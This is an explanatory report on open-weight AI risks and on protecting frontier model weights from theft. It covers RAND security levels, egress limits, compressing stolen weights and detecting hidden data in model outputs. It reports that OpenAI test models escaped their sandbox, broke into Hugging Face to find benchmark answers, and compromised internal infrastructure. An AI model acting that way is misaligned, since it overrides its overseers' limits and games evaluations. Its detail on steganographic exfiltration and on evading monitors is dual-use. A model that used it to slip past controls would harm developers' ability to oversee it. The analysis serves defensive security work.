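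The fix alone was not enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox, so GLM-5.3 also had to use a second, unpublished vulnerability. Mozilla patched it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 trying. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

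The safeguards failed here without any tampering. The researchers described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would, and none of the companies that served them the model, including Z.ai, refused or stepped in. A more careful company could have blocked the work, but no company could have done so if an attacker were running a private copy.

Software makers can reduce this danger without controlling the model. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attacker who needs less than two days can still break in between updates.

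### Research, privacy, price and independence

Researchers benefit most directly from published weights. They can look inside the model, retrain it and repeat an experiment on the same version, whereas a closed provider can change or withdraw a model during a study. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights to run TamperBench. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the former White House technology adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian says losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

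**Privacy** matters to organisations that don't want to send sensitive files to an outside company. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers can keep patient records there. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has similarly dismissed fears that Chinese models could give China's government access to users' systems, arguing that users can download the models and set their own restrictions. His argument is a good answer to worries about data reaching the developer, provided the user also controls the surrounding software. It doesn't rule out harmful behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider a particular risk when a model passes through many hands.

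*As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares the **prices** developers charged in July 2026 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50, Kimi K3 cost $15 and DeepSeek V4 cost 87 cents. These figures overstate the saving for some users, because a weaker model may need more attempts and a company that runs its own copy must pay for computers and maintenance. Still, any company with enough hardware can sell access to an open model, so the developer can't set the price alone. US officials suspect that distillation keeps some Chinese developers' costs down. If they are right, part of the saving comes at the expense of the companies whose models were copied.

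**Independence** means that nobody can take the model away. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a jailbreak. Anyone relying on a closed model could lose access through a similar decision, and customers abroad have no say in it. A business with a copy of an open model can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government decides. But it still depends on someone else for the next version, so this independence becomes less valuable as its copy falls behind newer models.

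### How Hugging Face used an open model in its own defence

OpenAI models carried out the breach at Hugging Face, which lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, explains that OpenAI had been testing the models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped and searched Hugging Face's data for the answers to a hacking benchmark. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

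Hugging Face's monitoring, which already used AI to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. The staff then had to work out what the intruder had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the logs to closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and said they had refused a large part of the work. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, running it on their own computers, and with its help analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data, or the stolen passwords and keys it referred to, left the company's systems.

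People have drawn different lessons from this. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports the exchange). Hugging Face's Delangue, whose business is built on open models, said defenders need tools they can use without anyone's permission. The company's own conclusion was more modest. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, and said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

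The modest version is more convincing, because GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand the intrusion rather than stop it. A closed provider could also have avoided the refusals by verifying its customers and giving known defenders a less restricted model, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its logs to an outside company. The case doesn't support keeping weights closed either, because the attacking models were closed and running at the company that made them.

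### Comparing a release with what is already available

The Firefox and Hugging Face cases show what open models can do. They don't show how much difference it made that someone published them, because attackers and defenders had other tools. A marginal-risk test tries to isolate that difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term has to include everything an attacker could use instead, such as closed models, older open models, ordinary hacking software or hired help. It also has to include anything that was about to become available anyway.

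Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 roughly six months behind the frontier on cyber skills. Because a closed model already had the same level of skill, releasing a model like this makes an existing capability available without monitoring or dependable safeguards. If, for illustration, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a month and 10% would succeed with the new open model, the number of extra successful attacks caused by the release depends on how many would have succeeded with the best alternative.

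| Best alternative without the release | Success rate with the alternative | Extra successful attacks per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 |
| An older open model | 2% | 80 |
| An equally capable closed model with fairly good safeguards | 5% | 50 |
| An equally capable closed model with useless safeguards | 10% | 0 |

For a model like GLM-5.3, the truth probably lies between the first row and the last. Blaming the release for every attack that uses the model assumes the first row, while saying the release can do no harm because a closed model has had the same skills for six months assumes the last. Closed models' safeguards do fail, as the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 suggests, but they seem to fail much less often than GLM-5.3's.

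The extra risk lasts only until attackers would have had an equivalent model anyway. If another developer would have published one three months later, the third row's 50 extra successful attacks a month would add up to 150.

Defenders can use the new model too. If they use it to cut the attackers' success rate from 10% to 7%, the total falls to 1,000 × (7% − 5%) × 3 = 60. If they cut it to 4%, the total is −30, so the release has prevented attacks on balance. Whether the release is harmful or helpful can therefore depend on how much defenders benefit, which is the number with the least evidence behind it.

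The risk added by an open-weight release six months after a comparable closed model also depends on who could use the closed model. If it was on general sale, criminals have had half a year to try to get past its safeguards. If its developer gave it only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, criminals have had no access to it, and the second row may describe the situation better. Releasing the open weights then adds more risk, although those defenders have had six months to prepare.

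A six-month delay helps defenders much less in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. An open-weight model that reached the same level six months later could not rely on such safeguards. Its developer could have filtered the training data, but a user might get around that by giving the model the missing information from a textbook.

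The test is also easy to abuse. Two developers can each excuse a release by saying the other is about to publish something similar. And if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, each added risk looks small and nobody counts the total. Comparing several releases with what was available on one fixed date would show how much risk they had added together.

### Bans, testing and who wants what

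Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The technology industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

The letter argues that open weights bring lower prices, more competition and greater control for customers. It concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks", including that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company can. It also points out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that when everyone relies on a few of them, a failure in one would affect everyone.

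According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter. A few days after it appeared, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never supported a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses. He would instead limit China's access to advanced chips, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

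He agreed with much of the letter but not with its confidence that wide access will help defenders more. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and said testing should settle the question. The evidence so far supports his doubt more than either side's prediction. Hugging Face's experience is one case in favour of defenders, the Firefox study is one in favour of attackers, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

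Nvidia also opposes a ban. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that the world needs both open and closed frontier models, and that open ones strengthen safety and cybersecurity. He has also said openly that wider use of AI sells more Nvidia computers. Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest. Critics such as Sacks warn that strict rules for open models could protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI publishes an open-weight model and signed the letter, but it had also been warning policymakers about powerful open models and wants a national system for evaluating new ones quickly.

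The companies agree on rejecting a blanket ban, but whether someone should examine a capable open model before its release is a harder question. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that someone should, and objects that the Trump administration's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. Meta had tested a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, that got into another company's systems, and it planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt that version from the same tests.

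The usual objection to reviewing an open model's safeguards is that it is pointless because users can remove them. Reviewers can address this by testing the model after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards, which shows what an attacker would have. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is a weaker answer, since a closed provider can refuse the training data or close the account.

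Testing also has to leave time to act on the results. Z.ai allowed two weeks for GLM-5.3, and Axios reported that it gave selected security partners access before the public release. Simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards in most of the tests that Fasano and colleagues published in September.

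## Who could steal frontier weights, and how well are they guarded?

Most discussion of weight security uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report draws on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class. The table follows the definitions as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

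| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
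| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

RAND also lists the minimum measures for each level. SL1 consists largely of what a modern cloud provider already supplies. SL2 applies standard good practice everywhere and keeps weights on servers rather than personal devices. SL3 reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights, because an attacker may already be inside. SL4 and SL5 rely increasingly on special hardware and isolation.

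The definition of SL5 is more tentative than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

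The levels also describe protection against one operation at a time. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and there are n independent attempts, then:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, a system that stops 95% of them has a 40% chance of losing its weights at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because the developer and the attacker can both learn from a failed attack. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, though they have many other targets.

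### Ways in

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to stealing them, in nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer crime: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login details, breaking the access control system, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a less protected copy. The other five are attacks on AI software or through the model's own answers; eavesdropping and other ways of reaching isolated data; physical entry; tampering with suppliers; and recruiting or pressuring people.

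The experts scored how feasible each of the 38 methods would be for each class of attacker against an ordinary technology company. Eight looked feasible only for states, and most of the rest are within reach of a gang or an insider.

Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten backup. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger, but differed widely on physical entry, suppliers and spying through people.

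RAND's AI category includes distillation because the study covers mimicking weights as well as copying them. According to eSecurity Planet, US agencies in September 2026 described distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Those campaigns count as attacks on weights under RAND's definition. But distillation doesn't give the attacker the weight file, so the accusations aren't evidence that the companies guard it badly.

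The feasibility scores date from before AI models became good at hacking. Excluding preparation, the computing for each of Epoch AI's 2026 attacks on Firefox cost about as much as the entire budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker. Each security level is defined by the attackers it stops, so a developer has to keep adding measures to stay at the same level when those attackers get better tools. RAND expected its lists to need revision for this kind of reason.

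Models may also attack from the inside. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that developers should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat. Fourteen months later, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical report, test agents started using an internal store of software packages in May 2026 to communicate with one another. In early July they compromised the store and caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to escape their test environment. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, so models in ordinary customer use would have faced more obstacles.

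A model that attacks the system hosting it doesn't fit any of RAND's five classes of attacker. It starts with access, as an insider does, but may have the technical skill of a professional team. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers what the field most needs. The experts ranked research on such models fifth for cost-effectiveness.

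### What a stolen model is worth

According to RAND, a thief who has a frontier model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use it. The architecture is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. It is little enough information for an engineer to memorize and take with them, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights file.

Running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND cited an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for inference and a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Prices have changed since 2024, but someone who steals the weights still avoids the cost of training, which is the largest single expense.

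The hardware is a bigger obstacle for some thieves than for others. A two-terabyte file would fill the memory of more than 60 top gaming cards, so a lone criminal couldn't run the model at home without compressing it drastically. The criminal could rent enough servers, but the company that owns them might notice. A state agency or a large technology firm may already have suitable machines and could run many copies at once.

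As with any open-weight model, the developer could no longer monitor the stolen copy or prevent others from removing its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief lacks the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that legitimate developers have for deploying models safely. A competitor could also distill the stolen model into its own, with no limit on the number of queries.

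Stealing a model's weights would not give the thief the ability to make the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, but much of the know-how is in code, documents and researchers' heads. That know-how is valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief with only the weights has the model as it was on the date of the theft, without the developer's later updates. The thief also lacks the agent software and other tools around the model, unless they steal those as well.

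A stolen model therefore loses value as free alternatives improve. If nothing else changes, its lead over open-weight models lasts for roughly:

months of advantage ≈ months until the planned release + lag of open-weight models

If open models are five months behind closed ones, someone who stole a closed model on its release day would have about a five-month lead over people using open models. Stealing it three months before release would extend that lead to about eight months. But after the release, anyone can pay to use the closed model, so the thief's remaining advantage is mainly freedom from its safeguards and its owner's monitoring.

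An obvious objection to expensive security is that it isn't worth the money if the protected capability will be freely available within a year. One answer is that defenders need those months, as with the early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and a theft would end their head start at once, perhaps without their knowing. The objection is stronger for an older model that open models have almost caught up with than for a newly trained one.

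Thiergart gives a different answer, which holds even if China draws level. She thinks the greatest danger would then be sabotage. A rival with access to the weights or training data could damage them, perhaps so subtly that the developer wastes months before noticing. She argues that sabotage would be most tempting once AI does much of AI research, because a developer might then lose its lead permanently after a short interruption. The claim about permanent loss is speculative, since nobody knows how quickly a developer could recover. But her general point is sound, because many of the defences that stop people copying weights also stop them changing weights. The case for security therefore doesn't depend entirely on how far behind China is.

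### Leaks and thefts so far

As of December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. In 2024, RAND had counted one, or perhaps two, leaks of a model that was among the best at the time. These findings are compatible because none of the cases RAND cites required a break-in.

The first leak was of Meta's LLaMA weights. In February 2023 Meta offered them to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. In the second, a strong model of unknown origin appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

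In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, one of whom passed them on. A frontier developer that keeps its weights on its own machines is less exposed to such leaks, but it would face the same risk if it let customers run the model on their premises, which is one of the five settings RAND considers. Neither leak exposed a current frontier model. LLaMA was a research model without the post-training of a commercial assistant, and Mistral already had a newer model than the one that leaked.

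In October 2022, NovelAI, a company that sells AI story-writing and image generation, reported a breach of its code repositories, and its image models were soon circulating online. This appears to be a theft of weights by an outsider. However, NovelAI had built the models by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, at a small fraction of the cost of making a frontier model. The case is a reason to read the claim of no confirmed thefts as applying only to leading general-purpose models.

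In one of two further cases from 2026, an intrusion at Fireworks AI exposed part of some customers' weights. This is the closest thing to a confirmed theft in the past year, although incomplete weights are not a working copy of a frontier model. Fireworks AI hosts other people's models, and a developer that rents machines or uses a hosting company depends on the provider's security as well as its own.

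The other case is only a claim. By 1 November, an anonymous user had put up a Hugging Face page for what burner22, in *numbat*, called a partly trained copy of Anthropic's next large model. The page describes about 14 trillion parameters in 772 pieces, totalling 7.72 terabytes. At 4 bits each, 14 trillion parameters take up 7 terabytes, and scaling factors could account for the rest. The figures are therefore consistent with each other, but that is weak evidence because anyone could invent figures that match.

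There are good reasons to doubt that the upload contains Anthropic's weights. The page lists only the first of the 772 pieces, which could not work as a model even if it were genuine. The uploader also says that the codename "numbat" appeared in an earlier leak of source code from Anthropic's coding agent, so anyone who had read that code could have known it. Nobody has established that the upload is genuine, and it shouldn't count as a theft unless someone does.

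Intruders and insiders have had more confirmed success with targets other than model weights. Bengio and colleagues mention a breach of Microsoft's email systems, and an intruder reached OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. None of these people is known to have taken weights, but each got past the security of a company with far more resources than most AI start-ups.

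### How secure are the laboratories?

The most specific public estimate is Thiergart's, from May 2025. She thought most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on SL4 and some others at a much lower level. If she was right, a typical laboratory could stop a professional hacker looking for an easy target, but could not reliably stop a well-funded gang or a determined insider.

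Thiergart said that no laboratory had published this information and that the estimate was her own, and she offered no data for it. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry that wants American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. That role gives her some basis for judging, but also a reason to stress how far the laboratories have to go. The estimate is now a year and a half old, and nobody seems to have published a newer one broken down by level.

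Even SL2 may have been too high a rating for some companies. She said in her talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, although she expected this to become rarer. RAND's SL2 list requires developers to store weights exclusively on servers, so a laboratory that allowed copies on laptops had not met all of SL2's requirements.

Other evidence is vaguer but roughly agrees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. They were discussing how to protect research ideas, but their levels include RAND's measures for protecting weights. The word "might" suggests that even RAND, which has better contacts in the industry than most outsiders, is unsure.

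Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard (AI Safety Level 3, on Anthropic's own scale) is one of the few written company standards that can be compared with RAND's scale. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it covers attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees, much as SL3 does. It also covers state programmes that attack broadly without singling out a target. It leaves theft by more determined state attackers to a higher standard, which Anthropic expects to need later. The standard sets out what Anthropic is aiming for but doesn't show whether it has succeeded.

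No public evidence shows that any laboratory has reached SL5. Bengio and colleagues expect some improvements to be quick, but think that securing buildings and the hardware supply would take years. Developers also don't see the classified warnings that governments have about foreign hacking groups. Gekker and colleagues argue that no company can deal with state attackers alone, and they recommend several forms of cooperation, including sharing these warnings.

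RAND's analysis assumes that the state attacker is foreign and trying to stay hidden. Weights would be much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services raid or pressure local companies, because those services can use the law and the police as well as hacking.

### Why outsiders can verify so little

Because RAND's levels are not a certification scheme, a laboratory that says it is at SL3 is giving its own opinion, and two honest laboratories could mean rather different things by it. RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and a company can reasonably use different measures to reach the same goal.

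Companies have a legitimate reason to keep the details of their defences private, since publishing them would help attackers plan around them. Independent auditors could inspect the defences in confidence and publish only a verdict. But Bengio and colleagues found that standard external audits of companies' safety frameworks did not yet exist, and that anyone else who tried to check had little public information to use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Anthropic for not setting a measurable threshold for its security commitment. Without one, even an auditor with full access would have to decide what counts as a pass.

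The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked trusted systems for sharing incident reports second among the field's most important needs and audit methods for AI companies seventh, so both were still largely missing in July 2026. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories and would gain from more auditing. They disclose this, and RAND had reviewers without a financial interest check the paper for bias. The ranking is also more credible because it came from the experts rather than the authors.

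Audits would also have limits. An auditor may examine a hundred systems and miss the one forgotten copy of the weights that an attacker finds. A team hired to break in for a few weeks can show that a laboratory's security is weak, but its failure is only weak evidence that a thousand state specialists would fail after years of trying. Confidence in SL1 to SL3 can come partly from testing, but at SL4 and SL5 it has to come mostly from examining the design, because nobody can hire a realistic opponent.

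### What the lack of known thefts is worth

The lack of a known theft by a state doesn't show that laboratories are well protected against states. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the developer. RAND reports that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

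The known leaks, of LLaMA, the Mistral model and NovelAI's image models, came to light because somebody posted the files. A state that stole weights would have strong reasons to keep them secret, since publishing them would help the developer close the security gap it had used and would give rivals the same model. Researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model was derived from another, which might expose a competitor selling a stolen model, but they can't test a model that a thief uses only in private.

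A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that someone has stolen a frontier model, and let d be the probability that such a theft would have become public. If no theft has become public, then:

probability of a secret theft = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 20%. For a gang that would sell the weights or demand a ransom, d might be 90%, and the silence reduces the probability to about 2%. For a state that would keep the weights to itself, d might be only 10%, and the probability falls only to about 18%. These inputs are illustrative, but whatever the value of p, silence is much stronger evidence against a theft that would probably have become known than against one that would probably have stayed secret.

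The absence of known thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen and sold a frontier model, but almost no evidence about whether the most capable states have stolen one. Two facts make theft by these states less likely, though they don't rule it out. Files of several terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a password or a page of research notes, and a state that can get much of the same ability through distillation has less need to risk a major operation.

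## How can a data centre keep weights from leaving?

A frontier model's weights are a large file that takes time to move out of a data centre. Defenders can make this slower still by setting an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Limiting network traffic doesn't stop a bribed employee from copying the weights to a hard drive, so the draft SL5 standard, the most ambitious plan for protecting weights, combines the limit with isolated networks, shielded rooms and vetted staff.

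### How much time an egress limit buys

The basic calculation is simple:

time to steal the weights = file size ÷ (compression × egress limit × share of traffic the thief can use)

Sending a one-terabyte file at 1 megabyte per second takes about 11.6 days, even if the thief has the whole connection. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size cuts the transfer time, and so the time the developer has to notice, to about 2.9 days.

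A lower cap would make a theft take longer, but the developer's own traffic has to fit under it. A service that produces a million tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, sends 4 megabytes per second, so it couldn't operate under a cap of 1 megabyte per second. Under a cap of 4 megabytes per second, a terabyte of uncompressed weights could leave in 2.9 days if the thief used all the traffic. Customers would notice if their answers stopped arriving, so the thief has to hide the data inside normal traffic. If a tenth of the traffic can carry hidden data, the theft takes 29 days.

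Redwood Research's 2024 blog post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* considers a stricter version that caps the total amount of data leaving the servers over the model's lifetime. If that total is smaller than the compressed weights, even someone with full control of the servers can't send the whole model out over the network. The service in the example sends about 126 terabytes a year, which would be far over such a cap.

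The post therefore suggests ways to send less. The servers don't need to send back the customer's question, the model's intermediate reasoning or its discarded drafts. The developer can also compress the answers by running one copy of a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, inside the protected area and another outside. The servers then send only what the outside copy needs to correct its guesses. In an optimistic case, this might take 0.1 bits per token. A million tokens per second would then need only 12.5 kilobytes per second, and at that rate it would take about two and a half years to send out a terabyte.

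A Redwood Research post put the chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically at about 25%, and the chance that they would at least be a useful defence at about 60%. The post's author disclaims expertise in security, and the figures depend on how much output a developer sells, which companies keep private. Upload limits also don't stop an intruder from running the model where it is, though this is less serious than theft because the developer can end it once someone notices.

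### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic appears to have made the first public use of the idea. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure environments that hold its weights. If outgoing traffic looks unusual, security systems can block it. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that, even after a serious break-in, a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being caught. Setting any limit at all had already been useful because it forced the company to work out where its data was going.

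Anthropic combined its egress limits with two-party control. An employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. In its full report on the new measures, Anthropic said it might one day have to move weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world, and described egress limits as a step towards this.

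Anthropic has never published its egress limit, so outsiders can't put it into the formula. The company's August 2026 risk report still lists egress limits among ten controls on weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. In its report, Anthropic also acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop state attackers who use previously unknown flaws.

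Anthropic's view of air-gapped networks has shifted twice. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote in May that initial discussions had left it sceptical that they were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, and it planned to move some inference into such environments soon. It has not published a figure for the reduction. The original goal, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), also included physical security to match, which the company largely set aside in favour of other work.

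### How small can a thief make the file?

Developers can compress a model only so far, because it must still run cheaply afterwards. A thief can compress it further, because the stolen copy only has to be small during the transfer and can then be repaired with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14. After a repair that used about 0.01% as much text as the original training, the model scored 54.9% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. When they shrank the model about 28-fold, the score fell further, to 48.4%.

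A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, dropping from 70.5% to 61.2% at about sevenfold compression, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The study suggests that larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps by as much as 160-fold for one with 70 billion parameters. The evidence for that figure is much weaker, because it is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and nobody ran the compressed model to see whether it still worked.

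The headline compression ratios also start from 16-bit weights, but many developers already store theirs at 8 or 4 bits. Compressing a trillion-parameter model from 8 bits per weight to 1.15 shrinks it from 1 terabyte to 144 gigabytes, a factor of about seven. At 1 megabyte per second, the theft would take 1.7 days instead of 11.6.

Brown and colleagues modelled the theft of weights from a service running a GPT-4-sized model of 3.6 terabytes. The times below follow from their assumptions that the thief controls 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily accounts, can use a tenth of what those accounts receive, and compresses the weights 32-fold.

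| What each account receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

Images and speech matter as much as compression because they are much larger than text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from the systems that send finished images and audio to customers, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold the weights.

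The chance of success depends on how quickly the developer catches on:

chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^(days needed)

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, compression raises the thief's chance of success in the text-only case from about 0.25% to 83%. If the chance of detection were 5% per day, the compressed text-only theft would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts, but the 3.7-day theft would still succeed 83% of the time. Better monitoring therefore helps most when something else has already slowed the theft.

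The study tested three defences that alter the weights. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%. A second defence regularly rearranges the weights, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model was much harder.

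The third defence, a forensic watermark, did best. It hides a 128-bit label in each copy of the weights, recording when and where the developer made that copy, which could help trace a theft to a particular data centre. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark, like any test of a model's origin, is no use against a thief who keeps the weights private.

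### Checking answers for hidden data

A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word. A compromised server could use those choices as a code, with "big" standing for 0 and "large" for 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer could read the message in text that looks normal. An egress limit can't stop this technique, called steganography, because the data leaves inside answers that the developer wants to send.

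The defence relies on a model's output being mostly repeatable. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every option, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore give the same answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then repeats a secret random sample of the requests, and the security team investigates answers that differ too much from the recorded ones. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the checker already has the whole text and can process every position at once.

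Even an honest server doesn't reproduce its answers exactly. Chips add numbers in different orders depending on how busy they are, and the tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The detector has to tolerate these mismatches, so an attacker can hide data in them, but much less than if any token were allowed. A free choice among 128,000 tokens carries 17 bits, while a choice between two nearly tied tokens carries one. If such ties occur at one position in a hundred, the attacker gets 0.01 bits per token.

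Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit on what can get through. Suppose the filter blocks any answer that is more surprising, given the seed, than τ bits per token on average. Then for an answer of ℓ tokens:

chance of delivering n secret bits ≤ 2^(ℓτ) ÷ 2ⁿ

At most 2^(ℓτ) different answers pass the filter, so the attacker can't send more than that many distinct messages. If τ were 0.05, a 1,000-token answer could carry about 50 bits, and the chance of getting 60 bits through would be at most 0.1%.

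The paper tests the detector on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the detector left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for theft. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a data centre with about a terabyte of traffic per day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a difference that would greatly affect the security team's workload.

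The 200-fold slowdown also applies only if the attacker could otherwise use all of the traffic. If the attacker could use only a tenth of it, as in the compression study, the slowdown is about 20-fold. Compressing the file to a seventh of its size would cut the 200 days to about 29.

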